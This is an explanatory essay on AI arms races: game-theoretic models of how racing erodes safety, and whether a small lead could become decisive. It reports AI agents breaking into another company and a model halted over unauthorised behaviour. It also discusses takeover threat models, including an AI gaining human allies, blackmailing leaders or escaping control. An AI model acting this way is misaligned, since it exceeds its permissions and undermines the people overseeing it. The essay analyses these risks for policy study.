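# AI arms races when the danger is disputed or a small lead could be decisive

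## AI races and the safety they give up

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state gains from building advanced AI before the others and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Most people take the goal to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most human cognitive work, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that far exceeds humans at that work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compete for customers and investors, while the United States and China compete for economic and military power, largely through companies based in each country.

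AI laboratories and governments both have strong reasons to hurry. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years, and the leading laboratories must outpace their competitors to earn that money back. It also quotes President Trump on the national stake: "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

A developer that takes precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour, securing its computers against thieves and holding the model back until its engineers understand it, will finish later than one that doesn't. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the pre-training of its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data) by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model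 to help build its successors. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, which interprets the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. He also rejects a full stop. His reasons include the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, but the first he gives, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

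Competitors do sometimes slow down. Nobody outside Anthropic can know how long it would wait if it had no competitors behind it, but its chief executive recommends a wait four to six times as long as the one the company adopted.

In most industries, a firm that cuts corners hurts mainly itself and its customers. The catastrophe people fear from advanced AI is a loss of control, in which a system pursues its own aims and its makers cannot stop it. Such a system would have no reason to spare the competitors who lost the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this a public cost because it threatens the developer and its rivals alike. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a precedent from the Manhattan Project, when the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction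 could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He privately urged the American government to delay. His colleagues' calculations made such an ignition look improbable, but some worry lasted until after the first test, and the government went ahead partly because it did not know how far Germany had got.

The incentive to take precautions depends heavily on who would suffer if something went wrong. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which a setback harms only the competitor that ignored safety, which gives each competitor a reason to be careful. If a disaster would harm everyone, a competitor's precautions protect it only if it wins, and taking them makes it less likely to win.

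Two conditions could make this trade worse. First, if the public or researchers dispute that AI is a threat at all, a competitor, or the voters and investors behind it, may see little danger in haste, even though the actual danger is unchanged. Second, the reward for cutting safety is greater if a small lead could give its holder lasting dominance over everyone else, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

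### Equilibrium

Theorists work out how much safety a race leaves by looking for its equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues explain the idea with two friends and two coffee shops. Each friend prefers a different shop, but both would rather sit together than sit alone at their favourite. If one is already at her favourite, the other does best to join her, and then neither gains by leaving. The same is true at the other shop, so both meetings are equilibria, although in each of them one friend is at the shop she likes less.

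An equilibrium can be stable without being good. In a race, every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but each might still lose by slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The article quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

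### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known calculation of how much safety developers keep when they race to build AI. It was first a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. Much later work extends or disputes it.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with all values between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. The winner's safety level *s* is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, there is a disaster.

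A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) reuses the model and gives the example of *e* = 0.4, at which a team regards another's victory as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

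The maximum capability μ affects how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 10, differences in skill between teams will usually be several points, and a team gains hardly anything by skimping. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can match the score of the strongest possible one by giving up half of its safety. A low μ describes a technology in which taking risks can make up for lack of skill.

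Precautions also benefit the team that takes them, because a team that wins without any is certain to cause a disaster and gets a payoff of 0. Taking fewer precautions raises a team's chance of winning but lowers the value of winning. Each team has to balance the two, and the balance depends on what it knows.

**No information.** Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, its own included. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. Against this stands the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the two are equal, and solving for *s* gives

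*s* = μ/(*en*),

or full safety if μ is at least *en*. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

**Private information.** Now each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not that of the others. It wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. A cut of ε raises that probability, and the team weighs the gain against the extra risk in the cases where it would have won regardless:

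ε*se*(*n* − 1)*x*ⁿ⁻² / [(1 − *s*′(*x*))μⁿ⁻¹] = ε(*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The term *s*′(*x*) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. It appears because stronger teams spend some of their strength on safety, which packs the scores closer together than the capabilities and makes overtaking easier. The solution is

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1. Weak teams take big risks and strong teams take smaller ones. The most capable team always wins, and on average it has a capability of *n*μ/(*n* + 1). Putting this average into the formula for *s* gives the expected safety, as long as no team reaches the ceiling.

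**Public information.** Finally, every team knows every capability. Only the gap between the top two matters, the frontrunner's lead in capability, written Δ. Say the frontrunner chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team must drop to just below *s* − Δ, and a victory is then worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it stays behind it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking stops paying when the two are equal (the paper gives the result, and this is one way to reach it), which happens at

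*s* = Δ/*e*.

This is the highest safety level the frontrunner can choose without risking defeat. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1 in capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and its victory ends in disaster nine times out of ten. The average lead among *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1), which gives the expected safety level as before.

The full formulas also cover the cases in which some or all teams reach total safety:

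| What teams know | Probability of disaster, low μ | Probability of disaster, higher μ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(*en*), if μ < *en* | 0 |
| Own capability | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)], if μ < *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)], if μ < *e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |

The paper plots these as curves. Some particular values (own calculation from the formulas) make the pattern easier to see:

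| Teams | μ | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These percentages are useful for comparing rows and columns, but they are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for any real race and the paper doesn't estimate either. In the model, danger falls when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more relative to risk-taking. More teams usually mean more danger, except under private information when μ is high. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

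### Why knowing more can be worse

In every row, ignorance is the safest state. Armstrong and colleagues themselves call this result surprising.

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't tell whether a small cut in safety would put it ahead. It is probably ahead or behind by more than the cut would gain it, so the cut mostly adds risk. A team that learns its own capability is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, because it will rarely win and its carelessness does harm only if it wins. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The second team can see that a small cut in safety would put it in first place. The frontrunner can see this too, so it has to cut its own safety until overtaking it is no longer worthwhile.

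Public information can also make a race safer. A frontrunner whose capability lead is at least *e* can be perfectly safe, because no team behind it finds it worthwhile to compete. This is why public information is safer than private information in the rows with *e* = 0.5. At higher μ, private information can be safer, because it leads to disaster only if all teams are weak at once. With two teams, the chance of that shrinks with the square of μ, whereas the chance that the top two are close, which is enough for disaster under public information, shrinks only with μ itself.

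Emery-Xu and colleagues look for both effects in history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Premier Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning them out like sausages. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Accurate information about Soviet missiles would have slowed that race. In the satellite race, news of a rival's progress had the opposite effect. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he pushed it forward after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed four months later. Both cases fit the theory, but the paper uses them as illustrations, and they are better evidence that countries hurried than that they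 gave up precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the no-information case was close to reality for AI, since organisations knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That is harder to believe now that companies publish their models' scores on common tests at release. The race has probably moved some way towards the public case, in which the frontrunner's caution depends on the size of its lead.

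### What the model assumes about danger and about leads

The model assumes that all teams agree about the danger. The number *s* is both the true probability that the winner's AI works and the probability every team assigns to it. A team's only reason to keep any safety is its belief that a careless victory is worth less, so a team that saw no danger would have no reason to keep any.

The model is just as absolute about leads. The team with the highest score wins, even if it is ahead by a thousandth of a point. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption and relax it. In their version, two states reach performance levels *k*₁ and *k*₂, each again capability minus safety, and the first state wins with probability

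exp(*mk*₁)/[exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.1 in performance, the state ahead wins about 52 per cent of the time at *m* = 1, about 65 per cent at *m* = 6 and over 99 per cent at *m* = 50 (own calculation). As *m* grows without limit, the 2013 model returns. Risk is generally higher when small leads decide more. Public information turns out to be more dangerous than private information only when *m* is high, with the switch at about 6 in the example the authors plot. Knowing nothing remains at least as safe as knowing one's own capability throughout. So one half of the paradox about information is sturdy, and the other half depends on races that a hair's breadth can settle.

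A lead can be decisive in two senses. It can settle who finishes first, which *m* describes, or finishing first can settle who rules afterwards. The model represents the second through enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team loses when a rival succeeds. A small lead that brings lasting dominance would combine a high *m* with a high *e*.

It is uncertain how high *e* can go. At *e* = 1, defeat is as bad as disaster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also treats the two as equally bad in its own model, but lists this assumption among the model's most important limitations, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If so, the table's rows with *e* = 1 describe an extreme, and *e* is low when catastrophe is much worse than defeat. Armstrong and colleagues point out that *e* could also exceed 1 if teams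 hated each other so much that they preferred disaster to defeat, but they set that case aside.

### Whether safety has to cost speed

These results depend on the assumption that safety subtracts from capability (*c* − *s*). Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questioned this assumption in a comment printed in *Superintelligence 28*, a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which presents the same kind of race. Brundage thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and doubted that safety and capability trade off as it assumes. Many AI researchers may care about safety for its own sake, and customers may reward companies that behave well. Work on near-term safety problems may bring enough benefit at each step to justify the effort. If the field turns to systems that work alongside people for long periods, making those systems safer may also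 make them better.

Events in 2026 lend this some support, because neglected safety delayed OpenAI's work twice. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, as Axios reports. In September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over unauthorised behaviour.

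The model can accommodate much of the objection. Suppose some precautions don't slow a team down, because customers insist on them or the product needs them, and only safety beyond that point does. Take two teams with μ = 0.5, *e* = 1 and no information. The race by itself would leave safety at 0.25. If these precautions bring safety to 0.6, no team gains anything by going lower, and the risk of disaster falls from 75 to 40 per cent (own calculation). Safety rises no further, because going above 0.6 would still slow a team down and hurt its chance of winning. If the precautions bring safety only to 0.2, they make no difference, because the teams would have chosen 0.25 anyway.

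How far Brundage's objection applies therefore depends on how much of the necessary safety is profitable. The objection seems strongest for faults that customers notice and that a company survives, such as break-ins and unreliable agents. It is weaker for a precaution that only prevents a disaster that has never happened, because no customer can compare a product that has it with one that lacks it. One participant in the reading group replied instead that there is little for anyone to do where incentives already help, so attention belongs on the cases where they don't. That is fair advice about where to direct effort, but it does not settle how common those cases are.

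Racing also leaves less time for safety research, however carefully a company designs its product. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that researchers use each generation of AI systems to study safety before the next arrives. If a race doubles the pace of development, they have half as long with each generation, and they will have done less safety research by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. Fierce competition also shifts people and machines from safety work to raising capability. A company could therefore take every precaution its customers reward and still reach a dangerous level of capability knowing less about how to control it than it would have without a race.

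## How a small lead could become decisive

Losing a race is most frightening if the winner could go on to rule everyone else. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages" high enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". Under this definition, a government could have such an advantage and never use it.

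Success in business or war usually requires much less than this. A company that reaches a market first may keep most of the customers for decades, but its rivals survive, and a government can tax it or break it up. A state may be unable to conquer another whose army is far weaker. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but it still can't safely invade.

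A state that alone has a terrible weapon may be able to destroy its enemies' cities but not rule them. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, suggests that domination may require a position that no present or future attack could overturn. The entry adds that the advantage is relative, so a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

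### The nuclear monopoly and the Spanish conquests

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Participants in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), another session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, disagreed about whether this was a decisive strategic advantage. One thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with the few weapons it had, built more while the Soviet Union was in disarray, and then dominated the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its factories to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might only have provoked Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

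The sceptic seems right about the first year or two, when the United States had few bombs and its bombers would have had to get past Soviet fighters and guns. An all-out effort to build more bombs might have changed that, and Bostrom says only that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to achieve one. The American monopoly ended after four years. A monopoly on a weapon could give a state lasting dominance only if that state could stop others from building it.

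The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a different sort of test, because Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Some members of the reading group doubted that technology explained these victories. The Spaniards captured or killed their opponents' leaders, carried diseases they were immune to, and were joined by many local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, replied that an AI trying to take over could also find human allies, for instance by advising one side in a war. He develops the comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, where he warns that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

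Both conquests suggest that a lead doesn't have to be enormous to be decisive against opponents who are divided and have no time to adapt. Neither meets Bostrom's definition, though, because Spain still had European rivals with similar ships and guns.

### The argument in four premises

The case that AI could make a small lead decisive, and that its holder would then dominate everyone else, needs four premises:

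1. AI progress becomes so fast that a short lead in time is a large lead in capability.
2. Rivals cannot copy or steal the frontrunner's technology in time.
3. The frontrunner can turn its capability into military or economic dominance before they catch up.
4. The frontrunner is willing to do so.

If the four premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41 per cent (own calculation). They probably aren't independent, because very fast progress would also leave rivals less time to steal the technology or prepare a defence.

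### How a short lead in time becomes a large lead in capability

Suppose that two developers follow the same path, one of them a fixed time behind the other, and that capability doubles at regular intervals. The frontrunner is then ahead in capability by a factor of

2^(lead / doubling time),

with the lead and the doubling time in the same units. Some values (own calculation):

| Lead in time | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
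|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

A three-month lead hardly matters in the first column but matters a great deal in the last. "Capability" here has to be something countable, such as the amount of research a company's AI systems can do in a day. Eight times as much research could produce much less than eight times as much military power, or it could be enough to find a weapon that nobody else has.

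Kokotajlo made a similar argument from history in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). By a soft takeoff he meant a transition to advanced AI that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing together. He argued that one project could still get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, though many people had concluded otherwise. He thought that several times in the last 300 years one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years is equivalent to one of 30 years. Leads of that length are common in technology, and he put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic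 advantage at 30 per cent or more.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the frontrunner has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the rival is a year behind. If everyone's progress speeds up tenfold, the rival will need only about five weeks to gain those 100 ideas. Leads in time therefore shrink as general progress accelerates, unless the frontrunner's private stock of ideas grows just as fast.

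Kokotajlo compares the developers to two cars joining a motorway, and discoveries that are open to everyone to a wind that pushes both cars equally. If both cars accelerate in the same way under their own power, the car that entered three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead, and the distance between them grows. If the wind supplies 90 per cent of the acceleration, the distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

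If capability doubles every 12 months, a 12-month lead makes the frontrunner's AI twice as capable as its rivals'. If the doubling time then falls to one month and the lead stays at 12 months, the frontrunner's AI becomes 4,096 times as capable. But if the lead also shrinks to one month, it is still only twice as capable (own calculation). Fast progress therefore turns a short lead into a large one only if the frontrunner's acceleration comes mainly from work that its rivals can't use.

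That could happen if AI systems did most of the research on their own successors inside one company. Bostrom calls the moment when a system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does the crossover point. In one simple model of his, the system improves at the rate

(*c* + *I*) × *I*,

where *I* is its capability and *c* is the constant effort of the people working on it. The first factor is the total effort, human and machine, and the second represents an assumption that a better system is also easier to improve. Capability doubles every 18 months while the people do all the work. At the crossover point *I* equals *c*, and the next doubling takes seven and a half months. Within 18 months of the crossover, capability has grown a thousandfold.

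Suppose a rival follows the same path three months behind. When the frontrunner reaches the crossover, the rival has 89 per cent of its capability. When the frontrunner reaches a thousand times the crossover level, the rival is at about eight times that level (own calculation). The rival is still three months behind, but the frontrunner is now more than a hundred times as capable.

### Whether AI research is becoming self-sustaining

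Bostrom offered his model only as an illustration, and its result depends on improvement getting easier as the system gets better. If improvement gets harder instead, AI could do most AI research without setting off an explosion. For example, if the first doubling of capability takes a year and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If each takes 20 per cent longer, ten doublings take 26 years (own calculation).

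AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. If they didn't, Anthropic would lose nothing by its 14-day wait before using a new model this way. AI could also take over a lot of work that doesn't depend on new factories. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that better algorithms probably account for at least half of AI progress. He expects automated researchers to speed up that part enormously.

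The main evidence against a small lead becoming decisive is that AI research seems to have diminishing returns. *Against racing to AGI* cites work by Miles Brundage and a co-author on what developers gain from more computing power and data. Each addition brings a smaller improvement than the last, so pushing the frontier forward takes more resources than catching up with it. Better algorithms might avoid this problem, because AI systems could find them without much more data or hardware. But the search for algorithms may also have diminishing returns, a question the paper leaves open.

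AI's growing share of research work therefore does not prove that a self-sustaining loop exists. Better evidence would be equal improvements arriving at steadily shorter intervals without a matching rise in chips, data and staff. As long as companies are adding all three at once, it is hard to tell how much of any acceleration comes from the AI itself.

### Whether rivals can copy or steal the technology in time

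Important technologies have usually spread quickly between great powers. Bostrom compared when the first and second countries acquired six of them. The gap was one month for human spaceflight, about four months each for satellites and intercontinental missiles, three years for the hydrogen bomb, four years for the atomic bomb and five years for missiles that carry several warheads.

The gaps between AI developers look shorter than most of these. Aschenbrenner recalls that OpenAI seemed far ahead of Google when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, but Google was a serious competitor a year and a half later. In 2024 he rated China's models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American laboratories. A year later, Brundage wrote in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues that companies' decisions were changing the competitive balance within weeks and months. With a doubling time of four months,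 a developer six months ahead leads by a factor of less than three. That gap would give a developer dominance only if it lasted until progress was much faster.

These comparisons cover only what companies have released or what outsiders have heard about. Any company can keep its best model for its own research, so the real gap may be wider or narrower than the public one. In cryptography, academics published two of the most important ideas in modern encryption in 1976 and 1978, but it later emerged that British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. Anyone comparing published work in 1975 would have missed the British lead. Kokotajlo imagines something similar for AI, with the leading companies keeping their discoveries secret just as progress takes off.

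If a company sells access to its best model, rivals can use the model's answers to train their own, a technique called distillation. Keeping the model private prevents this, but the company loses revenue and may fall behind companies that sell access to theirs. Kokotajlo thought investors would tolerate those losses for about five years, and pointed out that Google's parent company was then covering losses of roughly a billion dollars a year at its AI laboratory DeepMind. The amounts are now far larger, so fewer backers could afford to wait that long, although a government could.

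Theft may be a bigger obstacle to keeping a lead. A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a thief who copies them has the model. According to *Against racing to AGI*, experts in 2025 generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 would withstand a determined attack by a leading state. Reaching level 4 or 5 would take much more than a few months of quick fixes.

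Kokotajlo is less worried about spies. He expects leaks and spying to increase only slightly, because people and institutions will still work at human speed while research runs 10 to 100 times faster. England failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, whereas an AI company would have to guard one project for a few years. He also notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

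The bomb is a poor comparison because much of those four years went into producing the materials, whereas stolen weights will run on any suitable computers the thief already owns. But the thief gets only the model as it was on the day of the theft. If capability doubles every month, the frontrunner's latest system will be eight times as capable as the stolen copy after three months, unless the thief can improve the copy just as fast. Aschenbrenner fears that China could use a stolen automated researcher to start its own rapid cycle of improvement, and that it might even overtake the United States if it took fewer precautions.

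Whether China could do so would depend partly on computing power. Aschenbrenner estimated that a Chinese chip of the time cost two to three times as much as its American equivalent for the same performance. But the largest computing centres also need a great deal of electricity, and he noted that China had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

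Of the four premises, the claim that rivals cannot catch up in time seems to have the weakest support now. It would be stronger if companies protected their models much better, or if progress became so fast that a stolen model was out of date before the thief could use it.

### Whether capability becomes military dominance

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops had had time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which was about 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, defeated them in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be as decisive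 as the coalition's. If AI improved itself quickly enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

He believes this would hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers. Swarms of mouse-sized drones could sneak in and sabotage an enemy's weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile the enemy had.

Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, considers this very unlikely. Nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. As long as a laggard can do that, the frontrunner can't safely invade it, however good the frontrunner's drones are. Fearon compares an ordinary war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear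 war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, and few states care about anything more than their own survival.

A frontrunner could avoid nuclear retaliation only by destroying all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or by stopping every one the enemy used. To destroy them, it would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of machines would have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions. Fearon can't see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds of success.

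The defender has many ways to make the attack harder. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide submarines in inland waters such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal. It can also try to get around the frontrunner's missile defences. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and the defender could smuggle small bombs into the frontrunner's cities instead of using missiles. Russia's concern about American missile defences seems to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that a missile shield could not stop.

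The Gulf War is a weak precedent for a conflict with a nuclear state because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition might never have attacked if Iraq could have destroyed even a few American cities.

Fearon's argument is less secure if events move quickly. Many of the defences he describes would begin only after a state noticed the threat, and they could take years. A frontrunner that went from ordinary AI to superintelligence in a few months might face only the arsenal its rival had at the start. Fearon expects the frontrunner to be slow too, since even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, production lines, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner's billions of drones but a weaker one to hacking, which needs hardly any manufacturing. Fearon thinks a cyberattack on an enemy's command systems would disable them only temporarily,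 so a physical attack would still have to follow.

He admits that he has no defence against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. But he objects to crediting superintelligence with every power that physics allows, because then no policy could protect anybody. Even racing would make little sense, since people could not trust their own government with such powers either. This is a fair complaint about how people argue, but it doesn't establish which powers a superintelligence would have.

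*Against racing to AGI* also questions how big the lead would have to be. It finds it more plausible that dominance depends on the distance between competitors than on crossing a fixed threshold, as people often imagine. If AI advances through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and robotics has advanced slowly. If this is right, a lead that is small today will be decisive only if it has become large by the time the weapons are ready.

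### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

If AI and robots could do most work, a frontrunner might become dominant without fighting, by growing its economy much faster than other countries. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of per cent a year is plausible, and expects the leaders' economies to dwarf those of lagging countries within a decade at most.

The value of a head start depends on how long other countries take to follow. If a country with a quarter of the world's output grows by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 3 per cent, it will have 77 per cent of world output after ten years. If the others also reach 30 per cent growth after two years, its share stops rising at about 35 per cent (own calculation). With steady growth, a short head start therefore gives a country a larger share of the world economy, but far from all of it. One country could keep outgrowing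 the rest only if it kept others from adopting the technology, or if growth kept accelerating, so that whoever was ahead always grew faster.

A company would have much further to go than a state to gain a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and at 10,000 times it would have only a modest fraction of the world's output. He also thought governments would be quite likely to seize the assets of a company that grew so dominant. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano accepts that a major state could pull ahead in technology and win a war easily. Kokotajlo replies that companies wouldn't have to fight a government if they could take it over from within, through lobbying and activism enhanced by AI.

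Wealth also doesn't overcome nuclear deterrence, as North Korea shows. A country with most of the world's output could set the terms of trade and buy a great deal of influence, but it would not have a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition as long as several other states could still destroy its cities.

### Whether the frontrunner would use its advantage

The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to take over the world, although some prominent people, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favoured launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly and an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology. Stalin rejected the plan because the other powers could have outvoted the Soviet Union.

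Bostrom suggests several reasons why people hold back from seizing power even when they could. They dislike huge gambles, they follow moral rules, and conquest takes lives and money. They also have to worry that their allies will turn on them. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 might later push out the remaining 25, and everyone can foresee this.

Advanced AI could remove some of these restraints. A state would find it easier to justify disarming its rivals if it could do so without killing anybody. Aschenbrenner warns that a ruler with an obedient robot army and police force would no longer have to fear coups or revolts. Fearon cites work from the research organisation Forethought on a related danger, in which the head of an AI project, a head of state or a military officer builds an AI workforce loyal to one person. The decision to use a decisive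 strategic advantage might then belong to very few people.

Those people might have good intentions. Kokotajlo thought a project with this power might use it to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, much as it helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A rival subject to such enforcement may see it as little different from domination.

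All of this assumes that the frontrunner controls its own AI. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the rapid self-improvement that could turn a short lead into a decisive one would also make a loss of control more likely, in which case no human government or company would have the advantage. Kokotajlo's original argument was mainly about this possibility. He thought that an AI in the leading project might take over the world, but he didn't expect a group of people to do so.

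Rivals will have to decide how to act long before they can know how much power the frontrunner will gain or how it will use that power. The frontrunner's promises of restraint may not reassure them, because even a government that means to keep such a promise can't bind its successors. A rival may therefore treat a small lead as decisive even if it thinks one of the four premises is probably false.

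## How a decisive prize changes the pressure to cut safety

Whether a small lead decides who wins a race is a separate question from whether winning brings lasting dominance. Luck could largely decide who wins, for example, and the winner could still become dominant.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give examples of races with small and large prizes. When a new technology improves on an existing one, progress is fairly predictable, so the stronger competitor will usually finish first. But if the technology is only the next fighter jet, the loser is hardly worse off than the winner. In 1939 and 1940, by contrast, the first government to have an atomic bomb stood to gain enormously, but estimates of the uranium-235 it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so no government could tell how much sooner extra effort would produce a bomb.

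By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would finish the bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this made corner-cutting more attractive. Scientists had published important results on fission in open journals in the early years, whereas in 1945 the government went ahead with the first test despite Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by then, and withholding results to protect a lead is different from skipping a safety precaution. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing, which competition can't explain.

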